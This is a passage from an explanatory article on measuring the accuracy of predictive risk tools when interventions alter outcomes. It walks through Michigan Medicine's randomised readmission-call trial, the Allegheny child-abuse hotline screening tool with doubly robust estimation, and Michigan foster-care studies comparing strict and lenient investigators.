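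The researchers tried their test on data from a Japanese clothing website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found that position affected clicks in the men's data but detected no effect in the women's. The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000. Randomizing positions on a shopping page is harmless, but random predictions of death could move a curable patient to palliative care, and Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that ethical concerns may rule out such a test in some settings.

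### A lottery for phone calls

Michigan Medicine staff already telephoned patients after discharge to check on them, and the hospital estimated who was likely to return using the LACE index, a score based on length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidities (other illnesses) and emergency visits. The hospital was considering a newer model from Epic, the company that makes its records software, and wanted to know whether that model predicted readmission better than LACE. To compare them, it randomised which patients received the phone call and left the predictions unchanged.

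Ordinary records could not answer this question. Hospitals often call every patient above a cut-off, such as a LACE score over 10, so there are no high-scoring patients without a call, and the overlap condition fails. Inverse-probability weighting, a correction explained in the next section, requires some randomness in who gets the call.

The hospital therefore ran a three-month trial, described in the University of Michigan's *Hospital Readmissions Risk Prediction and Prevention (HARPP)*, in which a lottery tool in the records system replaced the LACE score in deciding whom to call. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, analysed the results for 1,518 patients. The lottery assigned 876 of them a call and left 642 as controls. The outcome was an unplanned return to Michigan Medicine within 30 days, so the study missed readmissions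 to other hospitals. Among the controls, 124 (19.3%) came back, compared with 152 (17.4%) of those assigned a call.

The trial chose its controls at random, as with the coin toss for families, so their outcomes show how often all 1,518 patients would have come back without a call. The researchers can calculate either tool's AUROC from the 64,232 pairs of a control who came back and one who didn't. This estimate is unbiased as long as nobody acted on the scores in some other way. By this measure, the Epic model predicted readmission moderately better than LACE.

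This method leaves out 876 patients, which makes its estimate of accuracy less precise. With only 124 readmissions among the controls, an AUROC of about 0.70 has a margin of error of roughly 0.055, so a modest difference between two tools is hard to detect. Chen and colleagues looked for a way to include the excluded patients without letting the calls distort the result.

### Why a simple average can pick the worse tool

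An easy way to use all the patients is to calculate the AUROC for each group and average the two. But the called patients' outcomes are Y1, and the calls may have prevented some readmissions. An invented trial can illustrate this, with three kinds of patient, 300 patients who get a call and 300 who don't.

| 100 of each kind in each group | Come back without a call | Come back with a call |
|---|---|---|
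| Unsure how to take their medicines | 50 | 20 |
| Advanced heart failure | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 10 |

Tool 1 gives its highest scores to the patients who are unsure of their medicines, followed by those with heart failure. Tool 2 reverses this order. Both tools put everyone else last.

| AUROC | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a call | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Patients with a call | 0.56 | 0.69 |
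| Simple average | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Tool 1 is better at predicting who would be readmitted without a call, but Tool 2 has the better average. Tool 1's average is worse because it gives its highest scores to the people the calls help.

Chen and colleagues derive the size of this distortion. Let p be the share of patients who get a call, r0 the readmission rate without a call and r1 the rate with one. Let c be the covariance between a patient's rank on the tool, from 0 to 1, and the change the call makes to that patient's risk. When calls work, that change is negative, so a tool that ranks the most helpable patients highest has a negative c. On average:

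simple average = (1 − α) × true AUROC + α/2 + β × c

where β = p / [r1(1 − r1)] and α = β × (r1 − r0) × (1 − r0 − r1)

In the example, β is about 2.8 and α is about −0.12. For Tool 1, c is −0.033, which lowers its average by 0.09. For Tool 2, c is zero.

The tool with the higher average is the worse one when its lead is smaller than β times the difference between its c and the other tool's. If its c is no higher than the other tool's, it is the better one. Here the lead is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.09, so the tool with the higher average is worse. (The paper's printed statement of this theorem reverses the inequality and puts accuracy where the covariance belongs, but its proof gives the condition used here.)

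### Reweighting the patients who got a call

The researchers' solution, nuisance parameter weighting, uses the called patients to reconstruct the group who would have been readmitted without a call. It makes two estimates of each tool's AUROC from the called patients and combines them with the estimate from the controls.

1. Use the controls to estimate each kind of patient's risk without a call. In the example these risks are 50%, 40% and 10%.
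2. Apply these risks to the called patients and ignore what happened to them. A called patient who is unsure of their medicines counts as half a person who comes back and half a person who doesn't, so the 100 such patients count as 50 of each. The weighted AUROCs are 0.70 for Tool 1 and 0.65 for Tool 2.
3. Make another estimate from what did happen to the called patients, by removing the effect of the call. For patients unsure of their medicines, the call lowers the risk by 30 percentage points. Add 0.3 to each one's count as a person who comes back and subtract 0.3 from their count as a person who doesn't. The 20 who came back now count as 1.3 each and the 80 who didn't as 0.3 each, which makes 26 + 24 = 50. The AUROCs are again 0.70 and 0.65.
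4. Average the results of steps 2 and 3, then average that with the AUROC from the controls, in proportion to the size of each group. Tool 1 scores 0.70 and Tool 2 scores 0.65, so the better tool wins.

Step 3 can give a person a negative weight. A patient who came back despite the call counts as −0.3 of a person who doesn't come back. This is odd but harmless, because the totals are still correct.

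The two estimates agree exactly here because the example has only three kinds of patient and no random error. In the Michigan trial, the researchers had to estimate each patient's risk and the effect of the call by applying machine-learning models to hospital records. They trained the models on some patients and applied them to the rest, so that no patient's outcome influenced that patient's own estimates. Each of the two estimates contains errors, and averaging them makes the result steadier. The method is unbiased only if the estimates of risk and effect are unbiased.

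### Two hundred patients or a thousand

To measure the method's benefit, Chen and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from the trial and tested whether Epic beat LACE. They looked for the sample size at which the test succeeded 80% of the time, a common standard for statistical power.

| Method | Patients needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Controls only | More than 1,000, of whom 423 are controls |
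| Simple average of both groups | Nearly 500 |
| Nuisance parameter weighting | About 200 |

Needing a fifth as many patients would make such trials much cheaper, but these figures come from resampling one trial at one hospital. They depend on the gap between Epic and LACE in that trial, so a hospital with a smaller gap would need more patients. Greater power also doesn't make a method correct. The simple average needs about half as many patients as the controls-only method, but the researchers proved that it is biased.

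Both this method and the simple average use every patient, so the gain in precision must come from the estimated risks, which replace a patient's yes-or-no outcome with a probability. With them, 200 patients give as much precision as 423 controls. But in a sample of 200, about 85 patients are controls and about 16 of those are readmitted, so the model that estimates risk has very little data to learn from. Step 2 also favors a tool that agrees with that model. If the Epic model resembles the risk model more closely than LACE does, because both draw on detailed hospital records, the comparison may favor Epic. The readmission data can't settle this, because nobody knows the true AUROCs.

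The researchers also tested the method on a dataset where both outcomes were known, which is rare. Laboratories had tested bacteria from urinary infections against several antibiotics, so the records showed whether each infection would resist either of two drugs. The researchers randomly hid one of the two outcomes, as a trial would, and ranked 31 prediction models. With up to 1,000 patients, the weighting method ranked the models more accurately than using the controls alone did, while the simple average ranked them less accurately than the controls alone.

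In simulated trials of 200 patients, weighting also beat the controls-only method for most models, even with poor estimates of risk and effect. But with poor estimates, it beat the simple average only when the intervention had a large effect or the model was fairly accurate. Chen and colleagues therefore advise anyone using weighting to check the quality of these estimates first.

### The patients who got no call

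The university's institutional review board exempted the trial from the rules for human-subjects research. The hospital was randomising a service it already provided, so the board classed the trial as quality improvement and waived patient consent. A later section covers the American rules on such exemptions.

The lottery kept the calling team at work and introduced no new treatment. But some patients whom the LACE score would have selected must have missed a call because of it, which harmed them only if the calls work. In the trial, the readmission rate was 2 percentage points lower among people assigned a call. If that difference is real, about 13 of the 642 controls were readmitted who would not have been if assigned a call. But the margin of error runs from a 6-point benefit to a 2-point harm, so the calls may have done nothing. By Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, a trial would need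 about 3,000 patients per group to have just a 50% chance of detecting a difference this small.

Other evidence suggests that the patients lost little. VUMC's *Follow-up calls don't impact readmission, mortality rates* (2020) reports a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, whose leaders concluded that a phone call alone is not enough to prevent readmissions. I.M. Matters' *Postdischarge care when a phone call is not enough* (2025) describes a review that advised hospitals to reconsider calling every discharged patient. The weak evidence that calls help justifies the lottery better than the fact that calls were routine, because many effective treatments are also routine and withholding one at random would hardly be quality improvement.

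The hospital could instead have paused the calls for a few weeks and scored everyone discharged in that time. Every outcome would then have been Y0, with no need for weighting. But the hospital would have had to send the calling team home or find it other work, and without a called group in the same weeks it would have learned little about whether calls help. At the trial's rate of recruitment, a pause of five or six weeks would have left about 642 patients without a call, as many as the lottery did over three months, and the lottery also gave an estimate of the treatment effect.

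That estimate would be useful once the lottery ended and the hospital went back to calling high-scoring patients, whose recorded outcomes would again reflect the calls. Ansari and colleagues give a formula for correcting precision in this situation:

counterfactual precision = measured precision + events prevented per flagged patient

For the families in world A, this gives 30% + 30% = 60%, the true figure. Suppose 30% of the patients the Michigan hospital flags and calls come back. If calls help them as much as they seemed to help the average trial patient, counterfactual precision is about 32%. Given the trial's margin of error, it could be from 28% to 36%.

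## The Allegheny child-abuse hotline: estimating missing outcomes from records

Michigan Medicine's lottery made the patients without a phone call a fair sample of everyone discharged. When a neighbour or teacher reports a concern to a child-abuse hotline, a call screener, not a lottery, decides whether anyone will investigate, and tends to choose the families who sound most at risk. The other families show what happens without an investigation, but they differ from those the screener chose. Researchers studying the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have tried to correct for that difference using only the county's records.

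### What happens to a call

Pennsylvania law divides reports into two kinds. The county must investigate every child protective services (CPS) report, which alleges physical, sexual or other abuse. It can choose whether to investigate general protective services (GPS) reports, which cover neglect, truancy and drug use by parents and make up about four in five of all reports. Staff either screen a GPS report in, sending it for investigation, or screen it out.

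Since August 2016 these staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Vaithianathan, the developer of the New Zealand model, built with colleagues. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the procedure in a review of research on the tool. A screener records the allegation, checks the names of everyone involved against the county's databases and receives a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the software labels the report high-risk and sets the default to investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it sets the default to no investigation. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do.

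### Three ways to score the same tool

Coston and colleagues studied more than 30,000 calls to this hotline. The bad event was a re-referral, meaning another report to the hotline within six months. Y0 was whether a re-referral would follow if nobody investigated the call.

An invented example shows how much the scoring method matters. A tool flags every call about a family with earlier reports, which is 100 of 200 calls.

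| | Calls | Re-referrals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| History (flagged), investigated | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| History (flagged), not investigated | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| No history, investigated | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| No history, not investigated | 80 | 16 | 20% |

The simplest method uses every recorded outcome. The records contain 28 re-referrals among the 100 flagged calls and 18 among the rest, so precision is 28% and recall is 28 / 46, or 61%. This method counts a flagged family as a false alarm if an investigation prevented its re-referral.

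An analyst could instead use only the 100 calls that nobody investigated, as the Michigan researchers could with their control group. Every outcome is then Y0. Precision is 12 / 20, or 60%, and recall is 12 / 28, or 43%. But screeners investigated most of the calls with a history, so only 20 of these 100 calls have a history, compared with half of all calls. Recall is too low because the method leaves out most of the families the tool correctly flagged.

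The remaining method estimates Y0 for every call. It assumes that, without investigation, the 80 investigated calls with a history would have been re-referred at the same rate as the 20 uninvestigated ones, which gives 60 re-referrals per 100 calls. The same reasoning gives 20 per 100 for calls without a history. Precision is 60% and recall is 60 / 80, or 75%.

| | All recorded outcomes | Uninvestigated calls only | Estimated Y0 for every call |
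|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 28% | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 61% | 43% | 75% |
| AUROC, with the flag as the only score | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The uninvestigated calls give the right precision here only because the flagged calls are all of one kind. A real tool flags many kinds of call, and this estimate would also be wrong if screeners had left mainly the milder ones uninvestigated.

Child-welfare researchers compare tools on recorded outcomes. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a California study that compared a predictive model with the state's existing questionnaire. Of the children the model rated very high risk, 74.9% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equal-sized group the questionnaire rated very high risk. But California was already using the questionnaire, so the comparison may be unfair for the same reason as when a hospital compares a new model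 with the warning system already on its wards.

### Weighting the calls nobody investigated

Inverse-probability weighting makes each uninvestigated call stand in for investigated calls of the same kind. The estimated rate of re-referral without investigation is:

(1/n) × Σ [(1 − T) / (1 − π)] × Y

The number of calls is n, and Σ sums over them. T is 1 if the county investigated the call and 0 if it did not, so 1 − T removes the investigated calls, whose outcomes are not Y0. Y is 1 if a re-referral followed. π is the probability that the county investigates a call of this kind. Dividing by 1 − π gives extra weight to uninvestigated calls of the kinds the county usually investigates.

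In the example, π is 0.8 for calls with a history, so each uninvestigated call with a history gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the 12 re-referrals among them count as 60. Uninvestigated calls without a history get a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so their 16 re-referrals count as 20. Precision is the weighted re-referral total for flagged calls, 60, divided by the number of flagged calls. Recall is that same 60 divided by the weighted total for all calls, 80, which gives 0.75.

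Working out π is easy when calls differ in only one way, but the Allegheny records hold more than 1,000 facts about each call. Researchers therefore have to estimate π with a statistical model, which may be wrong. If the model put π at 0.5 for calls with a history, the weight would fall to 2 and the 12 re-referrals would count as only 24.

Another option is to model the outcome directly. Let m be the estimated probability of a re-referral for a call of a given kind if nobody investigates. Researchers can train a model on the uninvestigated calls to estimate m, apply it to every call and average the results. If m is 0.4 for calls with a history but the true probability is 0.6, the estimated precision will be 40%.

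Doubly robust estimation, which Coston and colleagues recommend, combines the two:

(1/n) × Σ { m + [(1 − T) / (1 − π)] × (Y − m) }

The formula assigns every call its predicted risk, m, whether or not the county investigated it. It then adds a correction from the uninvestigated calls. For each of these calls, Y − m is the prediction's error, and the weight scales it up to cover the investigated calls of the same kind. The table applies the formula to the 100 calls with a history.

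| | m | Weight | Sum of m | Correction | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.6 | 5 | 60 | 5 × (12 − 12) = 0 | 60% |
| Outcome model wrong | 0.4 | 5 | 40 | 5 × (12 − 8) = 20 | 60% |
| Investigation model wrong | 0.6 | 2 | 60 | 2 × (12 − 12) = 0 | 60% |
| Both models wrong | 0.4 | 2 | 40 | 2 × (12 − 8) = 8 | 48% |

The estimate is correct if either model is correct. When both are wrong, their errors multiply, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate. In the last row, the outcome model is 20 points too low and the weight is 60% too small, so the estimate is off by 60% of 20, or 12 points.

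*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* shows that these performance estimates can be valid even when the tool under test is badly built. The adjustment can also use information that the tool doesn't use. For example, a county could use a screener's own danger rating to estimate π.

### The assumptions, and what happens when one fails

The method depends on three assumptions. One is consistency, which means that the recorded outcome of an uninvestigated call is its Y0. This would fail if investigating one family changed what happened to another, which Coston and colleagues think unlikely. The assumption also becomes vague if "not investigated" covers several responses. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff may offer services, referrals or other less intrusive support without opening a formal investigation.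 Y0 is then the outcome under the county's usual alternatives to investigation, which may include some help.

Exchangeability, or no unmeasured confounding, means that calls that look alike in the records would carry the same risk without an investigation, whichever way the screener decided. Nobody can test this with the records alone. Coston and colleagues consider it reasonable for the hotline because the data capture most of what screeners use, including their own ratings of risk and danger. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites one study that supports this view, in which screeners' decisions followed these ratings more closely than the tool's score. It also cites a study that gives reason for doubt, in which Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners and found that they used details of each allegation to work out what was happening in the family. A drop-down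 menu of allegation types is unlikely to capture all of those details.

Suppose the 80 investigated calls with a history sounded worse in ways nobody recorded, and would have had an 80% re-referral rate without an investigation. They would then have produced 64 re-referrals, and the 20 uninvestigated calls produced 12, so true precision is 76%. The doubly robust formula still gives 60%. Collecting more calls or using a better model won't correct the estimate, because the data don't include what made those calls sound worse.

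The third assumption is overlap, which CPS reports violate because the law requires every one of them to be investigated. Coston and colleagues suggest filtering out calls that are almost certain to lead to an investigation, since staff don't need a score to decide those. The results then don't apply to the excluded calls, which may be the most dangerous.

Overlap among the highest-scoring GPS calls now depends on supervisors overriding the tool. In the tool's early years, according to the county's review, they overrode about a quarter of the investigations that a high score made mandatory. Those calls are the main evidence of what happens to high-scoring families who are not investigated. If the county enforced its defaults strictly, it would lose that evidence, as any agency does when it follows a fixed cut-off (a later section describes a way around this in Wisconsin schools). But supervisors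 presumably override the tool for a reason, so these families may be safer than their scores indicate.

### Putting limits on what the records miss

Researchers can also allow for hidden differences by stating how large they might be. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, work out the range of accuracy figures that follows. In the notation used here, for any kind of call:

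risk without investigation = m + π × δ

Here m is the re-referral rate among uninvestigated calls, and δ is the unobserved rate that investigated calls would have had without an investigation, minus m. Exchangeability sets δ to zero. In the example where this assumption failed, δ was 0.2, so the risk was 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.76.

| Assumed risk of investigated calls, compared with uninvestigated calls of the same kind | Precision | Recall |
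|---|---|---|
| The same | 60% | 75% |
| Up to a third higher or lower | 44% to 76% | 67% to 80% |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 12% to 92% | 25% to 85% |

With no assumption at all, the range is too wide to be useful. The middle row is more informative, but someone has to defend the figure of a third. Asking how large a hidden difference would have to be to change a decision is often easier. Suppose the county would drop the tool if its precision were below 50%. That would require δ to be below −0.125. Without an investigation, the investigated calls with a history would then have had a re-referral rate below 47.5%, compared with 60% for the calls screeners left alone. That seems unlikely because screeners try to investigate the worst cases, so the county could keep the tool with some confidence.

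Rambachan and colleagues tested their method on personal loans from a large Australian bank, which can observe defaults only among the applicants it lends to. An analysis that ignored hidden differences between applicants who received loans and those who didn't suggested that a credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. The researchers then calculated how large those differences would have to be for the gap in accuracy to disappear. They prefer to set limits on outcomes because it is hard to judge how much unrecorded information influenced past decisions.

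Data can sometimes narrow the range. Researchers may be able to observe a related outcome for everyone, such as default on another loan. Or an agency may assign cases to its staff at random, so that similar cases go to stricter and more lenient decision-makers, as in the Michigan foster care study in the next section.

### The better model depends on the yardstick

Coston and colleagues trained two models on the Allegheny calls. The observational model learned from the recorded outcomes of all calls, which is standard practice. The counterfactual model learned only from uninvestigated calls, so it estimated Y0. They then compared the models using each of the three methods.

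| Scored against | Better model |
|---|---|
| All recorded outcomes | Observational |
| Uninvestigated calls only | About equal |
| Doubly robust estimates of Y0 | Counterfactual |

The counterfactual model seemed to overestimate risk when evaluated on the recorded outcomes. The doubly robust estimates showed that this model was well calibrated and that the observational model underestimated risk.

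This reversal is less conclusive than it looks, because the counterfactual model also supplied m in the doubly robust formula and so helped produce the estimates used to judge it. The correction term removes that advantage if the estimates of π are good. But if exchangeability fails, the model and the estimates will be wrong in the same direction. The researchers also ran a simulation of 100,000 cases in which they knew both outcomes. The recorded outcomes again favoured the worse model, and the doubly robust estimates came closest to the truth. However, the simulation satisfied all three assumptions by design.

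Two further checks don't depend on estimates of Y0. One compared the models' predicted risks with what social workers did after each call. If social workers judge risk well, predicted risk should be lowest for calls they screened out, higher for those they investigated, higher still for families they offered services, and highest for children they placed in foster care. The counterfactual model's scores followed this order. The observational model classified more cases as high-risk in the screened-out group than in any other, because it had learned that families who received effective help seldom came back. If the county had used the observational model to choose half of all calls for investigation, roughly the share it investigated at the time, it would have screened out nearly half of the children it later placed in foster care. With the counterfactual model, it would have investigated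 73% of all the children it later placed.

In the other check, the researchers used both models to predict foster placement among investigated calls, although neither was trained on placements. The observational model had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model had a modest 0.62. The gap is much larger than the margin of error of about 0.01. Still, these checks measure agreement with social workers, and a model could agree with them by making the same mistakes.

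### When successful help looks like bias

Recorded outcomes can also make a fair tool look unfair. Coston and colleagues give the example of teachers who use a model to decide which pupils need tutoring. Suppose 30 of 100 boys and 30 of 100 girls would fail an exam without a tutor, and the model flags exactly those 60 pupils. Tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only the boys attend, and they all pass.

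All 100 boys now pass, including the 30 whom the model flagged. The false positive rate, the share of passing pupils whom the model flagged, is 30% for boys and zero for girls. An auditor might conclude that the model is biased against boys, but it was right about everyone, and the school let the girls down. If the auditor uses Y0 instead of the recorded results, the false positive rate is zero for both groups.

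Giving everyone the same chance of help doesn't remove the problem. In a second classroom, teachers assign students to a lunchtime tutor at random, but the tutor is good only at preparing boys. The boys' recorded false positive rate is again higher. The researchers prove that equal error rates on recorded outcomes imply equal counterfactual error rates only under a balance condition that is unlikely to hold. In their experiments, a standard method for making a model fairer could widen the gap in counterfactual error rates.

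The counterfactual model also looked poorly calibrated by race when judged on recorded outcomes in the hotline data, because the county was more likely to investigate calls about Black families and, according to the researchers, investigation lowered their risk. The model was well calibrated for both Black and white families when judged on the doubly robust estimates.

### Re-referral and removal are decisions, not injuries

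A perfect estimate of Y0 in this study would give the chance that someone calls the hotline again. Some callers report families who are not dangerous, and many children suffer abuse that nobody reports. An investigation can also change the number of reports without changing the danger to the child, because it may put a family in contact with more professionals who are likely to report concerns.

The county stopped predicting re-referrals for a similar reason: high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The first version of the tool predicted both re-referral and removal from home, but later versions predict only whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The second version dates to December 2018 (Allegheny County, 2019).

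Removal is a more serious event, but caseworkers and judges decide when it happens. A model trained on past removals learns which families the system separated, including any it separated wrongly. Coston and colleagues also point out that the county records a placement only for cases it investigates, so screened-out calls can't be used to estimate Y0, the risk of removal without investigation. The county therefore had to choose between a stronger outcome and one whose Y0 it could estimate.

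The county's public descriptions differ on what the score predicts. Its web page says that the score estimates the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. A second page with the same title, from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, says that it predicts future involvement in child welfare. A child can be harmed at home without being removed, and the county can remove a child who would have been safe.

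### Risks that unfold over two years

Using an outcome that doesn't depend on an investigation, such as a serious injury, would avoid part of this problem. But over two years the hotline may receive several reports about the same child, each requiring a new decision. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) extends the weighting method to treatments that can start at different times.

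For the hotline, the method would stop following each child when the county first investigates, a step called artificial censoring. It would weight each remaining child by the inverse of the probability of having gone uninvestigated through every decision so far. If a child had a 50% chance of going uninvestigated after one report and a 40% chance after the next, the weight is 1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 5. Keeping only the children whom the county never investigated in two years would risk selection bias, as Keogh and van Geloven show for this approach, because the children left at the end would tend to be those whose situation never got worse.

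They adapt several measures of accuracy, including calibration and the c-index, a version of AUROC that accounts for when events happen. They illustrate the method with liver transplants, where doctors must judge how long a patient would survive with and without a donor organ. The assumptions are stronger here, because the records must contain everything that influenced each decision over time. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) instead calculates survival times under the counterfactual treatment, then applies the ordinary accuracy measures to them.

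### Before and after the county's tool

The county has also paid for evaluations of how its tool changed decisions and outcomes. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) found that the first version may have slightly reduced accuracy on one measure. The county says the evaluation's findings were one reason it introduced the second version.

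*Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) summarises a later study by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince at Stanford University, which compared about 31,000 children in GPS reports from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The chance that the county would investigate a GPS report rose by only 2 percentage points, but investigations shifted from low-scoring to high-scoring children. The researchers used CPS reports as a comparison because the county must investigate them whatever the tool's score.

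| Change after the tool | GPS reports | CPS reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cases opened for services after investigation | Down 20% | Down 18% |
| Re-referrals within six months | Down | Up |
| Removals from home within six months | Down | Smaller fall, not statistically significant |

Cases opened for services fell almost equally in both groups, so something other than the tool probably caused most of the fall. The results for re-referrals and removals are more favourable to the tool, but most of the later period overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic. Comparing the two groups removes the pandemic's effect only if the pandemic changed both kinds of report in the same way. That is doubtful, since GPS reports include truancy and schools were often closed. The county also changed its policies along with the tool, so the study can't separate their effects.

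The Stanford researchers treat fewer re-referrals among investigated children as a sign that the tool helped the county choose families who could benefit from an investigation. This finding concerns the tool's effect and can't show how well the scores predict Y0.

The Stanford study found smaller racial gaps after the tool's introduction. The gap in removals between Black and white children disappeared, although that change was not statistically significant. Allegheny County Department of Human Services also cites a study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan that used reports unaffected by the tool as a comparison. It estimated that the racial gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. In its summary of the Stanford study, the county calls the Rittenhouse study independent, but Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the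 team that built the tool. Randomised trials of similar tools, covered in a later section, avoid many of the problems with before-and-after comparisons.

### The tool in 2026

In 2026 the county's website still described the tool as in use. Critics have focused on how it treats parents with disabilities. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group objected that the county's data include behavioural health records that often reveal a disability. WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, carried a report that lawyers in the US Justice Department had urged people to file formal complaints about the tool. The advocacy group NCCPR (2026), which opposes such tools, doubts that the department is still investigating but doesn't know.

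On 31 March 2026 a federal judge allowed a lawsuit against the county to proceed, according to the local television station WPXI (2026). Andrew and Lauren Hackney allege that the county and six of its staff conspired to take away their parental rights because of their disabilities. The tool is not a defendant, but according to NCCPR, the family's lawyers claim that a caseworker told the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk."

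The county maintains that no investigator or other caseworker sees the score after a screener decides to investigate. If the Hackneys' account is right, a score reached someone who was not supposed to have it. Besides affecting the Hackneys, this could make the tool look more accurate, because caseworkers who know that a family has a high score may be more likely to seek the child's removal, and each removal would count as a correct prediction.

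## Foster care in Michigan: comparing strict and lenient investigators

The Allegheny estimates depend on the assumption that the county's records contain everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the family's risk. Researchers studying foster care in Michigan avoided that assumption by using the fact that the state assigns cases to investigators almost at random, and some investigators remove children from their homes more readily than others. In this section, the intervention is removal to foster care, and Y0 is whether a child would suffer maltreatment if left at home.

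### What nobody sees after a removal

Once an investigator removes a child, nobody can find out what would have happened at home, which makes this a case of selective labels. Bail courts have the same problem, because a defendant in jail can't miss a hearing.

Leaving removed children out of the data makes the remaining families look safer than the whole group, because investigators remove the children they think are in most danger. Counting removed children as safe is worse. A model trained only on the children left at home would also underestimate the danger that follows bad injuries. If a badly injured child stayed at home, there was probably a reason, such as the violent adult having moved out, and the records may not mention it.

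De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even if the records are complete. For example, the overlap assumption fails if investigators remove every child of a certain kind.

### Two investigators and a straight line

Suppose an office gives each new case to the next investigator in the rotation, and investigators A and B each receive 1,000 children. Because chance decides who gets which case, about the same number of children in each caseload would suffer maltreatment if all of them stayed at home. A removes 2% of the children, and 15.4% of those left at home later suffer maltreatment. B removes 6%, and 14.2% of those left at home do.

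B's figure is lower because B removed more of the children who were in danger. The maltreatment rate among children left at home falls by 0.3 points for each extra percentage point of removals. Extending this trend from A's 2% removal rate down to zero gives 15.4 + 0.6 = 16.0%, the expected rate for an investigator who removes nobody. That is the average Y0 for the whole caseload, so about 160 of B's 1,000 children would have suffered maltreatment if all had stayed at home. B left 940 children at home, and 14.2% of them, or about 133, were maltreated. The other 27 must be among the 60 children B removed.

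| B's caseload | Would suffer maltreatment at home | Would be safe at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Left at home | 133 | 807 | 940 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

If p is the share of children removed, h the maltreatment rate among those left at home and μ the rate if nobody were removed, the calculation is:

share of removed children with Y0 = 1 = [μ − (1 − p) × h] / p

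For B this is (0.160 − 0.94 × 0.142) / 0.06, or about 44%. If we treat B's removals as predictions of maltreatment, their counterfactual precision is 44% and their counterfactual recall is 27 / 160, or 17%. The method gives these rates for the group but can't identify which 27 of the 60 children were in danger.

Two investigators are too few for a real study, because even with 1,000 cases each, chance could easily produce a 1.2-point difference between their maltreatment rates. Researchers therefore fit the line through hundreds of investigators.

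### The idea came from bail courts

Economists developed this approach to study judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested whether an algorithm could choose defendants for detention better than New York judges did. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose additional people to detain from that group until the overall detention rate matched that of stricter judges. They then compared the remaining crime with the crime under the stricter judges.

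The same test works for the two investigators. A left 980 children at home, and about 151 of them suffered maltreatment. Suppose a tool picks 40 of the 980 for removal, bringing the total removed to 60, the same as B's, and 25 of the 40 are among those 151. That leaves 126 children who suffer maltreatment, compared with 133 for B, so the tool chose better than B did. This comparison needs no straight line because every outcome it uses was recorded. But it tests the tool only on the children A left at home, not on the 20 A removed.

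Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, added the extrapolation. They imagined a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so that the misconduct rate among the people released is close to the rate for all defendants. Such a judge may not exist, so they estimated this rate by extrapolating the trend across real judges, separately for Black and white defendants in New York City. They could then compare how often judges released Black and white defendants who posed the same risk. White defendants were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be released than Black defendants who were similar in their observed characteristics. Differences in risk explained less than a third of this gap, and the researchers attributed the other 3.6 points to discrimination.

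### How Michigan assigns cases

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to Michigan's child-protection service. The state hotline connects each caller to the screener who has been waiting longest. Screeners send about 60% of calls for investigation, and a local office then assigns each case to an investigator, usually by rotation. The investigator has 30 days to finish and may recommend removing the child. Supervisors and judges rarely disagree with the recommendation.

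The office departs from the rotation in two situations. Sexual abuse cases tend to go to experienced staff, and a new report about a recently investigated child often goes back to the same investigator. The researchers excluded both kinds of cases, which left 206,570 calls handled by 162 screeners from 2017 to 2019, and 244,576 investigations handled by 814 investigators from 2008 to 2019.

They counted a child as maltreated if the state opened another investigation within six months. This outcome is an agency decision and has the weaknesses already described for re-referrals in Allegheny. Its advantage for this design is that the first investigator has no say in it, because someone else must report the family again and a screener must send the report for investigation.

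For each investigator, the researchers calculated the removal rate and the re-investigation rate among children left at home, adjusting for ZIP code and year. They did this separately for Black and white children, fitted a line relating the two rates for each group, and read off the re-investigation rate where each line reached zero removals.

| Investigated children | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
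| Removed | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Re-investigated, among those left at home | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Estimated re-investigation rate if nobody were removed | 15.5% | 17.5% |

### A 55% gap in removals

Investigators removed Black children more often than white children, although white children were at higher risk by this measure. Investigators who judged risk equally well for both groups and treated them alike would have removed white children more often. The unadjusted gap in removal rates was 1.2 percentage points, and it grew to 1.7 when Baron and colleagues compared children with the same potential for maltreatment.

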